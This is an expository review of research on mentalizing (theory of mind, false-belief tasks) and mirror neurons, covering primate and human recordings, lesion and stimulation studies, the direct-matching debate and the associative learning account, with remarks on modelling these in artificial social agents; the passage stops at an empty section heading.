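# Mentalizing and Mirroring as Models for Artificial Social Agents

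## What are mentalizing and mirroring, and what would it mean to copy them?

Mentalizing and mirroring are two ways people seem to make sense of one another. Mentalizing, which psychologists also call theory of mind, means inferring what someone else believes, wants and intends, and using this to explain or predict what the person does. Mirroring means processing another person's act or feeling with the same machinery that produces it in oneself. Research on mentalizing grew rapidly from the late 1970s, and research on mirroring from the early 1990s. Engineers have since borrowed from both to build artificial social agents: robots, virtual characters and programs that have to anticipate the people or other agents they deal with.

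Suppose Anna and Ben are sitting at a cluttered table, and Ben reaches between the plates for a cup. Anna can see his grip, say two fingers through the handle. From the direction of his arm and the shape of his hand, she can also tell his goal, the immediate outcome of the act, which is to have hold of the cup. His intention, the further reason for the act, is harder to tell, because he would make much the same movement whether he wanted to drink or to clear the table. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on mirror neurons calls this the one-to-many problem. Anna will probably settle the question with facts outside the movement, such as whether Ben has started stacking plates.

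Now suppose Ben poured coffee into the cup and went to answer the door, and Anna drank it while he was gone. Ben comes back, unaware of this, and reaches for the cup to drink. The reach looks just as it would if the cup were full. To explain it, Anna has to attribute to Ben a belief she knows is false.

### Mentalizing: from a chimpanzee to the false-belief task

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one, meaning whether they impute mental states to themselves and to others. Premack and Woodruff called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because anyone who assumes them can use them to predict behaviour.

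Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests. She watched four half-minute videotapes of a person in a cage trying to reach bananas. In one tape the bananas hung from the ceiling, and in another they lay outside the bars. In the other two they lay outside the bars with a box in the way, and in one of these the box was weighed down with heavy cement blocks. The trainer paused each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the person solving the problem, and left the room to avoid giving hints. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

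It is less clear what the score means, as Premack and Woodruff acknowledged. Sarah could not have succeeded by matching objects in the tape to objects in the photograph, because every scene contained the same objects. But she might have recognised a familiar sequence and chosen its next step, which this experiment could not rule out. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. Premack and Woodruff called this empathy, and noted that it already involves attributing a purpose to the actor, though not any knowledge. They proposed testing for it by changing the actor. If Sarah's choices stayed the same, that would support empathy, while choices that changed with the actor would rule it out.

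Thirty years later, Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) partly answered the original question. In their experiments, chimpanzees took account of what another chimpanzee knew or did not know, but not of what it falsely believed, while six-year-old children took account of both. The theory of mind entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still describes false-belief understanding in apes as doubtful.

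False belief became the standard test because an observer can predict an action based on a true belief without any notion of belief. If Ben rightly thinks the cup is full, Anna can predict his reach just by looking at the cup. Bloom and German (2000) reason that when the belief is false, a correct prediction shows that the observer takes the mental state, rather than the state of the world, to be the cause of the action.

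Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, turned this into a task for children, which runs as follows:

1. The child watches a character put an object in one place and leave.
2. While the character is away, the object moves to a second place. The child sees this and the character does not.
3. The character comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where the character will look.

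The right answer is the first place, where the object no longer is. None of the three- to four-year-olds gave this answer in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since when the four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases. Children who passed also worked out, 85% of the time, that a character who wanted to mislead a rival would send the rival to the object's actual location, because the character believed the object was still in the first place.

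Passing this task is better evidence than failing it, because a child might have some idea of belief and still fail for other reasons. Bloom and German point out that the child must also follow two characters through a story, grasp that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations. However, children who were merely confused ought to guess. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, young children instead consistently name the place where the object really is, and children worldwide go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years. Some researchers have claimed that infants already understand false beliefs, but the findings conflict and most of the field is unpersuaded.

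### Mirroring: cells that respond to doing and seeing

The evidence for mirroring began with *Understanding motor events* (1992), in which Di Pellegrino, Fadiga and colleagues recorded from single nerve cells in the macaque's premotor cortex, a region that helps to prepare movements. These cells were active when the monkey grasped, held or tore something. Many also became active when the monkey sat and watched an experimenter pick up food, put it down, or take it from someone else's hand. Often a cell responded only to the sight of the movement it helped to control. *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (1996) named these cells "mirror" neurons and proposed that their activity underlies the understanding of actions. Researchers still dispute what exactly they encode.

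### A theory of minds, or one's own mind as the model

The false-belief task and the monkey recordings don't show how Anna gets from what she sees to what Ben thinks. Philosophers and psychologists have two main explanations.

According to theory-theory, people understand minds the way scientists understand electrons, by applying general principles about things nobody can see. One such principle might be that people who want something, and believe that an act will get it for them, tend to do the act. Anna assumes that Ben wants coffee and believes there is some in the cup, applies the principle, and predicts that he will reach for it. Theory-theorists disagree about where the principles come from (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, 1997). Some posit a module, a special-purpose mental device that is inborn in some versions and a product of experience or culture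 in others. Alison Gopnik and others think that each child builds the theory from evidence and revises it as a scientist would, adding the idea of false belief at around age four. Deaf children with hearing parents miss much of the talk about what people think and want, and many are adolescents before they reach the milestones that hearing children reach before school. This delay fits a theory built from evidence, but it would also fit a module that needs conversation to start working.

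Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal launched in 1986, holds that Anna does not need the principles because she can use her own mind as the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) says that instead of storing information about what makes people tick, "we just do the ticking for them". Anna pretends to want coffee and to believe that the cup is full, then feeds these pretend states into her own decision-making, which produces a pretend decision to reach for the cup. Instead of acting on this decision, she ascribes it to Ben.

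The two theories are hard to tell apart experimentally because both can explain the same results. When the three-year-old points to the wrong place, a theory-theorist can say that the child's theory does not yet include the idea of a false belief. A simulation theorist can say that the child runs the simulation but forgets to replace its own knowledge with the character's. The psychologist Paul Harris still found support for simulation in research on child development. Gopnik and Josef Perner argued against it, though Perner later accepted a mixture of the two theories.

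Even what counts as simulating is disputed. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Anna does not simulate Ben merely by producing in herself a state that resembles his. Someone who knew enough about vision could reason from facts to a mental picture of what another person sees, but they would be using a theory, however good the picture. Hurley therefore required reuse, meaning that the state must come from the same mechanism that produces Anna's own states of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia requires both resemblance and reuse of the same kind of mechanism.

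Mirror neurons looked like reuse at the level of single cells, so in 1998 the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese and the philosopher Alvin Goldman tied them to simulation. When Anna watches Ben grasp the cup, cells that would take part in her own grasping become active. In their account, Anna starts a plan to grasp, holds it back, and labels it as Ben's. They also relied on a 1995 experiment in which researchers stimulated people's brains with magnetic pulses. Watching someone grasp an object made the watchers' own muscles easier to excite, but only the muscles they would have used for that movement. Simulation theory predicts this match between observer and actor, while theory-theory does not.

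This supports simulation, but only to a limited extent. Theory-theory does not predict the match but is compatible with it, and the readiness in Anna's hand could be a by-product of seeing the grasp rather than her means of understanding it. Gallese and Goldman proposed only that mirror neurons are a primitive form of simulation or its evolutionary forerunner. The cells link an observed movement to a plan for that movement. In the cup scene, this can explain how Anna understands the grasp, but not how she understands that Ben wants coffee, still less that he is mistaken.

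Researchers have since distinguished two brain systems. In macaques, the mirror system lies mainly in the ventral premotor cortex, towards the side of the frontal lobe, and in the inferior parietal lobule further back. Recordings from human patients hint that it is more widespread in humans. The mentalizing network consists chiefly of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobes, and the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, together with the superior temporal sulcus and the precuneus. Ferrucci, Nougaret and colleagues (2021), in *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*, describe the two systems as working together, with the mentalizing areas more active when people consider why someone acts than when they consider how. They also note that classic mirror neurons cannot distinguish who is acting. If a cell in Anna's brain responds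 both to her own grasp and to Ben's, some other part of her brain must distinguish self from other.

### Copying the function, the procedure or the structure

An engineer can copy a human mechanism by copying the task it performs, the steps it uses to perform that task, or the physical parts that carry out those steps. The vision scientist David Marr held that a mental ability needs explaining at all three of these levels.

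A robot waiter might have to decide whether to take Ben's cup away. Its designers copy the function of mentalizing if the robot correctly predicts what Ben is about to do by any method, including statistics from thousands of earlier meals. They copy the procedure if the robot goes through the same steps as a person. Under theory-theory, the robot would keep an explicit record of Ben's beliefs and desires and use rules to derive his actions from them. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) likens one version of theory-theory to the "belief-desire-intention" style of programming, for which ready-made languages exist. Under simulation theory, the robot would run its planning software on Ben's beliefs instead of its own. The designers copy the structure if they wire the robot's controller like the brain, for example with units modelled on the premotor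 and parietal areas that respond both when the robot grasps something and when its camera picks up someone else doing so.

Two minds can be alike in result, procedure or structure without being alike in all three. Hurley's expert on vision arrives at the same picture as the person who simulates, but by a different procedure. Heal described a mind with two separate decision-making mechanisms that follow identical principles, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones. This mind follows the same procedure as one that uses a single mechanism for both, but its structure is different.

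Evidence for one therefore does not justify copying another. The false-belief results, which concern function, give a good reason to want an agent that can predict what a mistaken person will do, since people are often mistaken, but they do not favour building it with rules over simulation. The macaque recordings, which concern structure, show that certain cells respond both to performing an action and to seeing it, but giving a robot similar units would not by itself make it understand people. Cuzzolin concludes that neuroscience cannot yet strongly inform the design of a machine theory of mind.

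Even firm proof that people simulate each other's minds would apply only partly to machines. Simulation works between Anna and Ben because their minds are alike. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence about a stranger should use its own thinking as the model. This is sensible to the extent that the machine's thinking resembles the stranger's, but a robot that never drinks, for example, has only a poor substitute for thirst.

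Computing terms can blur these distinctions. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by numerical connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Despite the name, a neural network copies the structure of the brain only very loosely. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and writes by making such predictions repeatedly. If a language model is given the story of the cup and answers that Ben will try to drink from it, the answer is evidence about function, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model used anything like a theory, a simulation or neither.

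## What do mirror neurons encode, and do they explain how we understand actions?

Gallese and Goldman gave mirror neurons only a modest part in understanding people, but other researchers have claimed more. According to the direct-matching hypothesis, when Anna sees Ben grasp the cup, her own plan for grasping is activated, and this activation is her understanding of what he is doing. She does not have to infer the movement's meaning. *Motor Representation of Actions in Children with Autism* calls this "a pre-cognitive, direct understanding of the observed action".

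This is a claim about what understanding consists of, which is stronger than the claim that mirroring helps. The philosophical paper *Mirror Neurons and Social Cognition* examines whether mirroring constitutes social understanding, causes it or merely correlates with it. Each possibility implies a different result when mirroring fails. If activating the plan is the understanding, people who have lost the plan for an act should no longer understand that act. If mirroring is one cause among several, losing it should make them slower or less accurate. If it only accompanies understanding, losing it should make no difference.

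### The best evidence for direct matching

Activating a plan amounts to understanding only if the cells respond to what an act achieves, and not just to how it looks. Umiltà and colleagues tested this in monkeys by hiding the end of a grasp behind a screen. According to *Neuroanatomical substrates of action perception and understanding* (Urgesi, Candidi and Avenanti, 2014), premotor mirror neurons fired both when the monkey saw the hand reach the food and when the monkey could only infer that the hand was about to grasp food behind the screen.

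Fogassi and colleagues (2005) extended this work from goals to intentions. They recorded from the inferior parietal lobule while monkeys watched someone grasp an object to eat it or to place it somewhere. Some mirror neurons responded differently in the two cases, and according to Urgesi and colleagues, some were already active during the initial grasp, before the next movement began. In the cup scene, such a cell would be active when Ben takes the cup to drink but not when he takes it to clear the table.

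Iacoboni and colleagues (2005), in *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, tested almost exactly this scene on people. Twenty-three volunteers watched film clips in a brain scanner. Some clips showed a hand grasping a mug with nothing around it. Others showed only the setting, which the journal's synopsis, *Predicting the Future* (2005), describes as either a neatly laid tea or the crumbs and crumpled napkin left afterwards. The rest showed the grasp in one of these settings, so the hand seemed to be taking the mug to drink or to clean up. The grasp in a setting produced the strongest signal in the premotor area that represents hand actions. They concluded that this area helps people understand intentions, and that the motor system does so automatically.

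The clips differed in more than intention. Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, point out that a mug on a laid table is surrounded by more objects than a mug on its own. Seeing an object can itself prompt the motor system to prepare a movement, such as gripping a teapot. The clips of the setting alone control for this only partly, because they contain no hand.

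### Recordings from people

A brain scanner tracks blood flow in regions that contain enormous numbers of cells, so it cannot show that the same cells are active when a person acts and when the person watches someone else act. Researchers need electrodes inside the brain to show that. In *Single-Neuron Responses in Humans during Execution and Observation of Actions*, Mukamel, Ekstrom and colleagues (2010) recorded from patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their epilepsy. They recorded 1,177 neurons in 21 patients, according to Live Science's *Mirror Neurons Allow Us to Understand Each Other*.

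Some of these neurons responded both to performing an action and to seeing it, but they were in the medial frontal and medial temporal cortex, not in the premotor and parietal areas where researchers had found mirror neurons in monkeys. UCLA Health's *UCLA researchers make first direct recording of mirror neurons in human brain* notes that the locations included regions for vision and memory. Other cells became more active when the patient acted and less active when the patient watched. Mukamel suggested that this drop might stop people from copying whatever they see, and might help them tell their own actions from other people's. The recordings show that humans have cells with mirror properties, but not that people use them to understand actions.

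More recent recordings, made closer to the areas in question, show less mirroring than the monkey work would suggest. In *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026) studied two people with paralysed limbs who had implants in the motor cortex and in the superior parietal lobule, near the top of the head. The participants either tried to lift, slide or rotate an object with one hand, or watched a hand do it. In the motor cortex, 45% of the recorded units (single cells or small clusters of cells) responded when the participants tried to act, but only 11% when they watched. In the parietal area the figures were 46% and 26%, and many units there preferred the same action in both conditions.

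One participant was then instructed to attempt an action while a video showed a hand performing the same action or a different one. The parietal units carried no detectable information about the video when the participant could ignore it, but they did when the participant had to report afterwards what the hand had done (Bougou, Gamez et al., 2025, preprint). Motor cortex activity reflected the instructed action in both cases. These results are hard to reconcile with automatic mirroring, at least in these areas. However, neither participant could perform the movements on screen, which may have weakened the overlap. The analysed recordings also came from outside the premotor and inferior parietal areas where mirror neurons are best established. One participant had an implant in the inferior parietal lobule, but the researchers excluded its recordings because the activity did not change reliably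 with the task.

Many other researchers use electrodes on the scalp to measure the mu rhythm, an electrical oscillation of roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second over the brain's movement and touch areas. The rhythm weakens both when people move and when they watch others move, and researchers treat this "mu suppression" as a sign of mirroring. *Sensorimotor cortex as a critical component of an 'extended' mirror neuron system* defends the practice by arguing that the rhythm behaves much as monkey mirror neurons do. For example, it weakens more when people see moving hands than bouncing balls, and more when a hand acts on an object than when it merely holds a position.

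Attention could produce the same pattern. The alpha rhythm, which comes from the visual areas at the back of the head, has the same frequency and weakens when people watch something attentively. Electrodes over the movement areas pick up some of it, and a hand taking hold of an object is probably more interesting than a bouncing ball. To distinguish mirroring from attention, researchers need to measure the rhythm at the back of the head as well and compare the two.

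Even a clean scalp recording would reveal little about single cells, because each electrode sums the activity of so many. The preprint by Bougou and colleagues illustrates the problem with a different signal, recorded from implants. When participants watched actions, fast electrical activity pooled over the tissue around each electrode changed on every channel, including in the motor cortex, where few individual units responded. Bougou and colleagues think this is because the pooled signal draws on many more cells than they could record separately. The signal may also reflect input arriving in an area whose own cells hardly fire.

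### How much doing and watching have in common

Many mirror neurons don't fit the simplest picture, in which each fires for one kind of act, whoever performs it. A cell might fire most strongly for a pinch when the monkey grasps and for a whole-hand grip when it watches. Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, note that in many studies roughly half or more of the cells that respond during both performing and watching respond differently in the two conditions.

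Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) examined this mismatch in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*. They trained two macaques to grasp four objects, each with its own grip: a sphere with the whole hand, a cylinder with the fingers but not the thumb, a ring with a hooked index finger, and a small cube between finger and thumb. The monkeys also watched an experimenter grasp the same objects. Of 433 premotor neurons, 285 were active both when the monkey grasped and when it watched, so they counted as mirror neurons. The other 148 were active only when the monkey grasped.

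Chatzimichail and colleagues ranked the four grips by how strongly each of the 240 mirror neurons with enough trials fired, once for performing the grip and once for watching it. In 67 neurons (28%), the two rankings agreed well enough for the researchers to call the neuron congruent.

Cells that match poorly one by one might still match as a group. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to identify the grip from the activity of all the cells while the monkey watched. When given the activity recorded while the monkey grasped, the classifier identified the grip better than chance from the middle of the movement until the end of the hold. Training on grasping and testing on watching also worked. But this success depended entirely on the congruent cells. The other cells contributed only after a mathematical procedure had searched for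 combinations of activity that varied together in the two conditions, and even then only weakly.

The overlap can also be estimated from patterns of joint activity. Ten patterns taken from watching accounted for 67% of the variation among the cells during watching but only 27% during grasping. Ten taken from grasping accounted for 65% during grasping and 33% during watching. Zhao and Schieber, using different methods and three other monkeys, also found mostly distinct patterns in the two conditions but could partly align the two sets.

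The cells seem to follow the hand's movement. Chatzimichail and colleagues measured the position and speed of the wrist, thumb and index finger, and the gap between finger and thumb. They could predict the cells' activity from these measurements, and vice versa. Measurements from a fifth of a second early in the movement were enough to predict activity that differed from grip to grip. Different cells carried the information at different times. Leaving out the cells that were most informative at one moment made the classifier worse around that moment but not at others.

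These findings make it hard to regard a mirror neuron as a cell that represents a goal. Such a cell should fire for "grasp" regardless of who is grasping or which grip they use, and for as long as the goal stays the same. But most of these cells changed their order of preference between doing and watching, and different cells carried the information at different points as the hand closed. Chatzimichail and colleagues also cite earlier recordings by Bonini and colleagues, in which 71% of ventral premotor neurons were selective for grip and only 13% exclusively for goals.

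The findings also suggest that the cells that distinguished grasping to eat from grasping to place may not encode purpose. People often move their hands slightly differently when they reach for the same object for different purposes. If the experimenter did so too, the cells might have been responding to the difference in movement. The hidden grasp is harder to explain this way, because the monkey couldn't see the end of the movement. But a cell that helped predict where a hand would be next could still fire if the monkey had seen the reach begin and knew there was food behind the screen.

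The experiment does not show that premotor cells ignore goals, because the goal was the same on every trial, to grasp and hold the object. Each object also had only one grip, so some of the apparent information about grip could be information about the object. Chatzimichail and colleagues think movement is the better explanation, partly because they had found earlier that it accounted for more of the activity during watching than the objects did. They accept that information about grips and goals often coexists.

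The premotor cells that were active only when the monkey itself grasped tracked its hand movements about as well as mirror neurons did. Mirror neurons differ in that part of this activity recurs when the monkey watches someone else move. If that is right, seeing a grasp activates something that partly overlaps with the observer's own plan for it, which is a weaker match than the direct-matching hypothesis assumed.

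### Silencing cells in a model

Recordings of mirror neurons can't show what the cells do for the monkey. Researchers could test this by switching the cells off and seeing what the monkey could no longer do, but mirror neurons are scattered among other cells, and there is no practical way to switch off only them. Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026) switched them off in a simulation in *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model*.

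Their data came from 355 neurons in three areas of the macaque brain: the anterior intraparietal area (AIP), which handles the visual features of objects, and the premotor areas F5 and F6. Monkeys had heard a tone that told them either to grasp an object or to hold still, and had watched an experimenter do the same task. The model is a recurrent neural network, in which units feed back on one another, with one unit for each recorded neuron. The input *x* to unit *i* changes over time according to the equation

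τᵢ · dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + I

The term −*x* makes the input fade at a rate that depends on the time constant τ. The sum adds the firing φ(*x*) of every other unit, multiplied by the strength *w* of its connection to unit *i*. *I* combines outside signals, such as the sight of the object or the sound of the tone, with background current and noise. Training adjusted the connections until each unit's firing resembled that of the neuron it modeled. Guglielmi and colleagues trained 20 such networks from different starting points, and the correlation between simulated and real activity averaged 0.94.

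They then set the firing of chosen units to zero and measured how well a classifier could still read the network's activity. They distinguished excitatory units, which raise the activity of other units, from inhibitory units, which lower it.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | What happened when units fell silent |
|---|---|
| The monkey grasping or holding still | Silencing inhibitory units did the most damage. Among excitatory units in F5 and F6, non-mirror units mattered more than mirror units. |
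| The experimenter grasping or holding still | Silencing inhibitory units again did the most damage. Among excitatory units in AIP, mirror units mattered more than non-mirror units. F5 and F6 showed no such difference. |
| The monkey grasping or the experimenter grasping | Silencing excitatory units had little effect in any area. Silencing inhibitory units in F5, and especially F6, caused a marked drop. |

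The AIP result favours the case for mirror neurons, since the mirror units there mattered more than neighbouring units for decoding someone else's action. But it is not very secure, because when Guglielmi and colleagues tested directly whether the gap between mirror and non-mirror units differed between watching an action and performing it, they found a significant difference in F5 and F6 but not in AIP. The classifier also only had to tell a grasp from no grasp, which requires much less than understanding the grasp.

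The third result concerns how a brain with mirror neurons can still tell who is acting. In the model, information about who was acting was plentiful and depended mainly on inhibitory units, whether or not they were mirror units. But Guglielmi and colleagues gave the network separate sets of input connections for doing and for watching, so they built in part of the distinction. They report that the network's internal activity also differed between the two conditions without any input.

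The partial overlap in the monkeys that grasped four objects contrasts with a result from Guglielmi and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell three objects apart when an action was performed and tested it when one was watched, or the reverse, and it did no better than chance. The two studies differed in brain areas, tasks and classifiers, any of which might explain the discrepancy. At the least, whether researchers find a common code seems to depend a good deal on where and how they look for it.

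Silencing a model is also very different from silencing a brain. Many different sets of connections can reproduce the same recordings, and Guglielmi and colleagues warn that the connections in their model show how activity in one unit relates to activity in another, not how the cells are wired. They inferred which neurons were inhibitory from the shape of the electrical signals, and they left out other areas that respond to actions and could partly compensate in a living animal. Most importantly, the network never has to perform or recognise a grasp, so a fall in the classifier's accuracy means that information is missing from the simulated activity, not that a monkey would be confused. The results are best treated as predictions to test in animals.

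### What damage and disruption do to understanding

Studies of people with brain injuries, and of volunteers whose brain activity researchers briefly disrupt with magnetic pulses, provide more direct evidence. Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reviewed a decade of this evidence and concluded that mirror areas contribute to low-level processing of observed actions, such as distinguishing one grip from another, but not to high-level interpretation, such as working out why someone acts. They also found strong evidence that these areas help people copy body movements, and good evidence that the motor system helps listeners tell speech sounds apart in noise, but they concluded that attempts to trace autism to "broken mirrors" had failed.

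The evidence from patients fits the first half of the verdict well. Urgesi and colleagues combined 11 studies with 361 patients and found that damage in three regions was associated with poor performance on tests of perceiving and understanding actions. Two of these regions, the inferior frontal and inferior parietal cortex, belong to the mirror system. The third is a temporal lobe region that processes the sight of moving bodies, so these abilities do not depend on the motor system alone. Most of the tests asked patients to recognise a moving figure from points of light, tell similar actions apart or spot mistakes. Urgesi and colleagues acknowledge having much less evidence about final intentions, such as whether an actor means to deceive.

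An older experiment is difficult for direct matching to explain. Patients with damage to the left parietal cortex had severe trouble performing and imitating actions, yet had little or no difficulty judging whether someone else had carried out a sequence correctly. If understanding an action consisted of activating one's own plan for it, people who could no longer produce the action properly should also be bad at judging it. Other patients with similar problems do have trouble understanding gestures, so the two abilities are often impaired together, but not always.

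Magnetic stimulation lets researchers choose which site to disrupt, but the results are easy to over-interpret. Michael and colleagues (2014) disrupted the premotor cortex and then gave people three tasks of increasing difficulty. People had to pick out the action they had just seen, match it to the right object, or choose the object that suited both the action and its context. Disrupting the hand area impaired judgements about hand actions but not mouth actions, and disrupting the mouth area did the opposite. Michael and colleagues took this as evidence that the premotor cortex has a role in action understanding. But Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, points out that stimulation impaired all three tasks about equally. If the premotor cortex identified goals and interpreted context, disrupting it should have impaired the harder tasks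 more. The simplest explanation is that stimulation impaired perception of the action, which all three tasks required. Catmur adds that the disruption might have spread to visual areas through learned links between seeing and performing actions.

Thompson and colleagues designed a test to separate the two steps. Thirty-six volunteers read a short phrase, saw a still picture of a hand miming an action, and said whether the phrase fitted the picture. The phrase named either the action ("to turn") or what the researchers called the intention ("to open"). A control task used household appliances, with phrases such as "to rotate" and "to cool" for a fan. During each trial the researchers stimulated either the left inferior frontal gyrus, a mirror area, or, for comparison, the top of the head.

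Stimulating the mirror area slowed answers about hands from 788 to 885 milliseconds on average, with no reliable effect on answers about appliances. It slowed judgements about actions and intentions equally, and people who slowed more on actions also slowed more on intentions. This would be expected if people have to identify an action before they can work out the intention behind it, and if the mirror area contributes only to identifying the action.

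Thompson and colleagues then scanned 37 people during the same tasks. Nine of 21 mirror regions responded more when people identified hand actions than when they identified what appliances do, but none responded more to intentions than to actions. Four regions that had responded to other tests of mentalizing did respond more to intentions than to actions. One was the precuneus, which the researchers had located using stories about false beliefs.

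The intention "to open" names only the immediate outcome of turning something, so the experiment bears more on goals than on reasons like wanting to drink or clear the table. If anything, this makes the result worse for direct matching, because mirror neurons were meant to capture goals. Pattern analysis, which looks for information in the fine detail of a brain scan, supports the same conclusion. In a passage quoted in the 2022 talk *Motor Mindreading?*, Heyes and Catmur say that mirror areas represent concrete actions, such as opening a particular bottle, rather than the general goal "to open".

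### The defenders' reply

Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) reports that Gallese remains surprised by the "acrimony" the research attracted. Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" means. Guglielmi and colleagues concede that the original proposal never defined the term independently, so experimenters trying to test the proposal instead tested recognition, discrimination or prediction. Someone who counts recognising a grasp as understanding it can accept nearly all the evidence from patients and brain stimulation as support for the proposal.

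Defenders also argue that mirror areas encode more than the movement itself. Urgesi and colleagues point to patients with damage to the left inferior frontal cortex who had trouble choosing the right object for a drawing of an action. They also cite experiments in which stimulating this region impaired people's ability to match actions by their outcome, regardless of the grip. These findings are the best evidence that mirror areas help us recognise goals, and they conflict with the scans of Thompson and colleagues. They don't rule out Catmur's explanation, though, since a person who sees an action less clearly will also be worse at matching its outcome.

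A newer argument uses the evidence about hand movements to support the defenders' view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes research suggesting that people move differently depending on what they mean to do next, so their movements carry information about their intentions. The observer's motor system could use these differences to select the most probable chain of acts, such as grasping and then placing, and so link the grasp to its purpose. On this account, an observer needs cells that follow the hand from early in a movement. Thompson and colleagues' experiment could not have detected such a process because it used still pictures.

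This role for mirror neurons is plausible, but smaller than their role under direct matching. The activated plan is now evidence about Ben's intention, to be weighed against other evidence such as the stacked plates, rather than the understanding itself. It helps only when different states of mind produce different movements, so it cannot reveal Ben's mistake about the emptied cup.

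## How do people learn to copy what they see others do?

Mirror areas may do little to explain why Ben acts, but they seem to help people copy movements. Suppose Ben swallows some cold coffee and wrinkles his nose, and Anna wrinkles hers too. She can see Ben's nose but only feel her own, and she can't see the muscles that move either of them, so it isn't obvious how her brain picks the right muscles. Matching a movement you see to movements of your own body, which may be different, is called the correspondence problem. *Sensorimotor cortex as a critical component of an 'extended' mirror neuron system* notes that the problem is even harder when the two bodies can't do the same things.

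Learning to copy hand movements is less of a problem than learning to copy facial expressions. In *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) point out that a person's own grasp looks to them much like someone else's, so they can learn how the sight of a grasp corresponds to making one by watching themselves. To learn this for a facial expression, they need a mirror or another person.

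Meltzoff and Williamson defend the view that babies are born able to match the acts they see others perform with the acts they feel themselves perform, because the brain represents both in a common form. The main alternative is that each child learns this match through experience.

### Linking what is seen to what is done

Cook, Bird and colleagues (2014), in *Mirror neurons: From origin to function*, set out the learning theory, which they call the associative account. In this account, a baby is born with some brain cells that respond to the sight of actions and others that help to produce them. Weak connections link the two groups, but those between cells for the same action are not consistently stronger than the rest. When the baby sticks out her tongue and her father sticks out his in reply, the cells for doing and seeing that action are active at about the same time, and the connection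 between them grows stronger. After enough of these exchanges, the sight of a tongue coming out activates the motor cell that helps to move the baby's own, which makes that cell a mirror neuron.

This is the same general kind of learning that teaches a dog to expect food when it hears a bell. The two events must occur close together in time, and one must predict the other. If the father stuck out his tongue just as often when the baby did nothing, she would learn little. The need for prediction stops the brain from linking every sight and movement that coincide.

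Babies get plenty of experience that can link the sight of a movement with the feel of making it. They spend much of their waking time watching their own hands, and adults playing with them face to face imitate them about once a minute. Later, children dance and play sports with others who are making the same movements, and spectators at a match wince together. Sounds can also provide a link. Lip-smacking sounds much the same whoever does it, so a baby can connect the look of someone else's lips with the feel of her own.

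This process doesn't require the observed and performed acts to be alike, which helps to explain some unusual mirror neurons. Some fire both when the monkey sees an experimenter put food down and when it picks the food up, acts that often follow each other. Others came to respond to the sight of pliers gripping food after the monkeys had seen tools used this way, and evolution can't have prepared them for pliers. Many of these neurons responded more to the tool than to a hand.

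### Training the mirror system to run backwards

Catmur and colleagues tested the associative account by pairing mismatched movements. They showed 44 people videos of a hand moving either its index finger or its little finger sideways. As in the 1995 experiment on grasping, they used magnetic pulses to make the viewers' muscles twitch, this time targeting one muscle for each finger. Each muscle tended to twitch more when the viewer watched the finger that muscle moves. The researchers kept the 16 people who showed this mirror effect most clearly and randomly divided them into two groups.

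Both groups then watched 864 finger movements and responded to each as soon as they saw it. One group moved the same finger as the hand on the screen. The other group moved the index finger when they saw the little finger move, and vice versa. The second group took 450 milliseconds on average to respond, compared with 275 in the matching group, but they became faster with practice.

A day later, the matching group's twitches showed the same pattern as before. In the other group the pattern had reversed, and watching an index finger move now excited the little-finger muscle more, and vice versa. Both groups had seen and made each movement equally often and differed only in the pairing, so the pairing must have caused the reversal.

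About an hour and a half of training was enough to reverse the match between seeing an act and doing it, which is awkward for the idea of an inborn matching device. If natural selection had favoured such a device because it helped our ancestors understand each other, it would probably also have protected the device from experiences that disrupt the match. Those experiences are common, since people often respond to an act with a different one, as when Ben lets go of a cup and Anna takes hold of it. In *Mesmerising mirror neurons* (2010), Heyes acknowledges that both theories allow experience some influence, but she finds it telling that training gave the response a new, equally orderly form rather than merely damaging it.

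The experiment shows that learning can change the match in adults, but not that learning created it. A baby could be born with a rough match that experience later changes. The experiment also had few participants, and the researchers had chosen them for their strong mirror effects.

The training may instead have left the mirror response intact and added a slower rule, such as moving the little finger on seeing an index finger move. Barchiesi and Cattaneo found no effects of this kind of training until 320 milliseconds after the observed movement began, which would fit a slower rule. Cavallo, Becchio and colleagues (2013) tested the timing again with a similar finger task in *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation*. According to Cook and colleagues, the effects appeared at 200 milliseconds, as early as mirror responses. They also argue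 that Barchiesi and Cattaneo's task probably measured responses to where a movement went in space, rather than to the movement itself.

### The case for an inborn match

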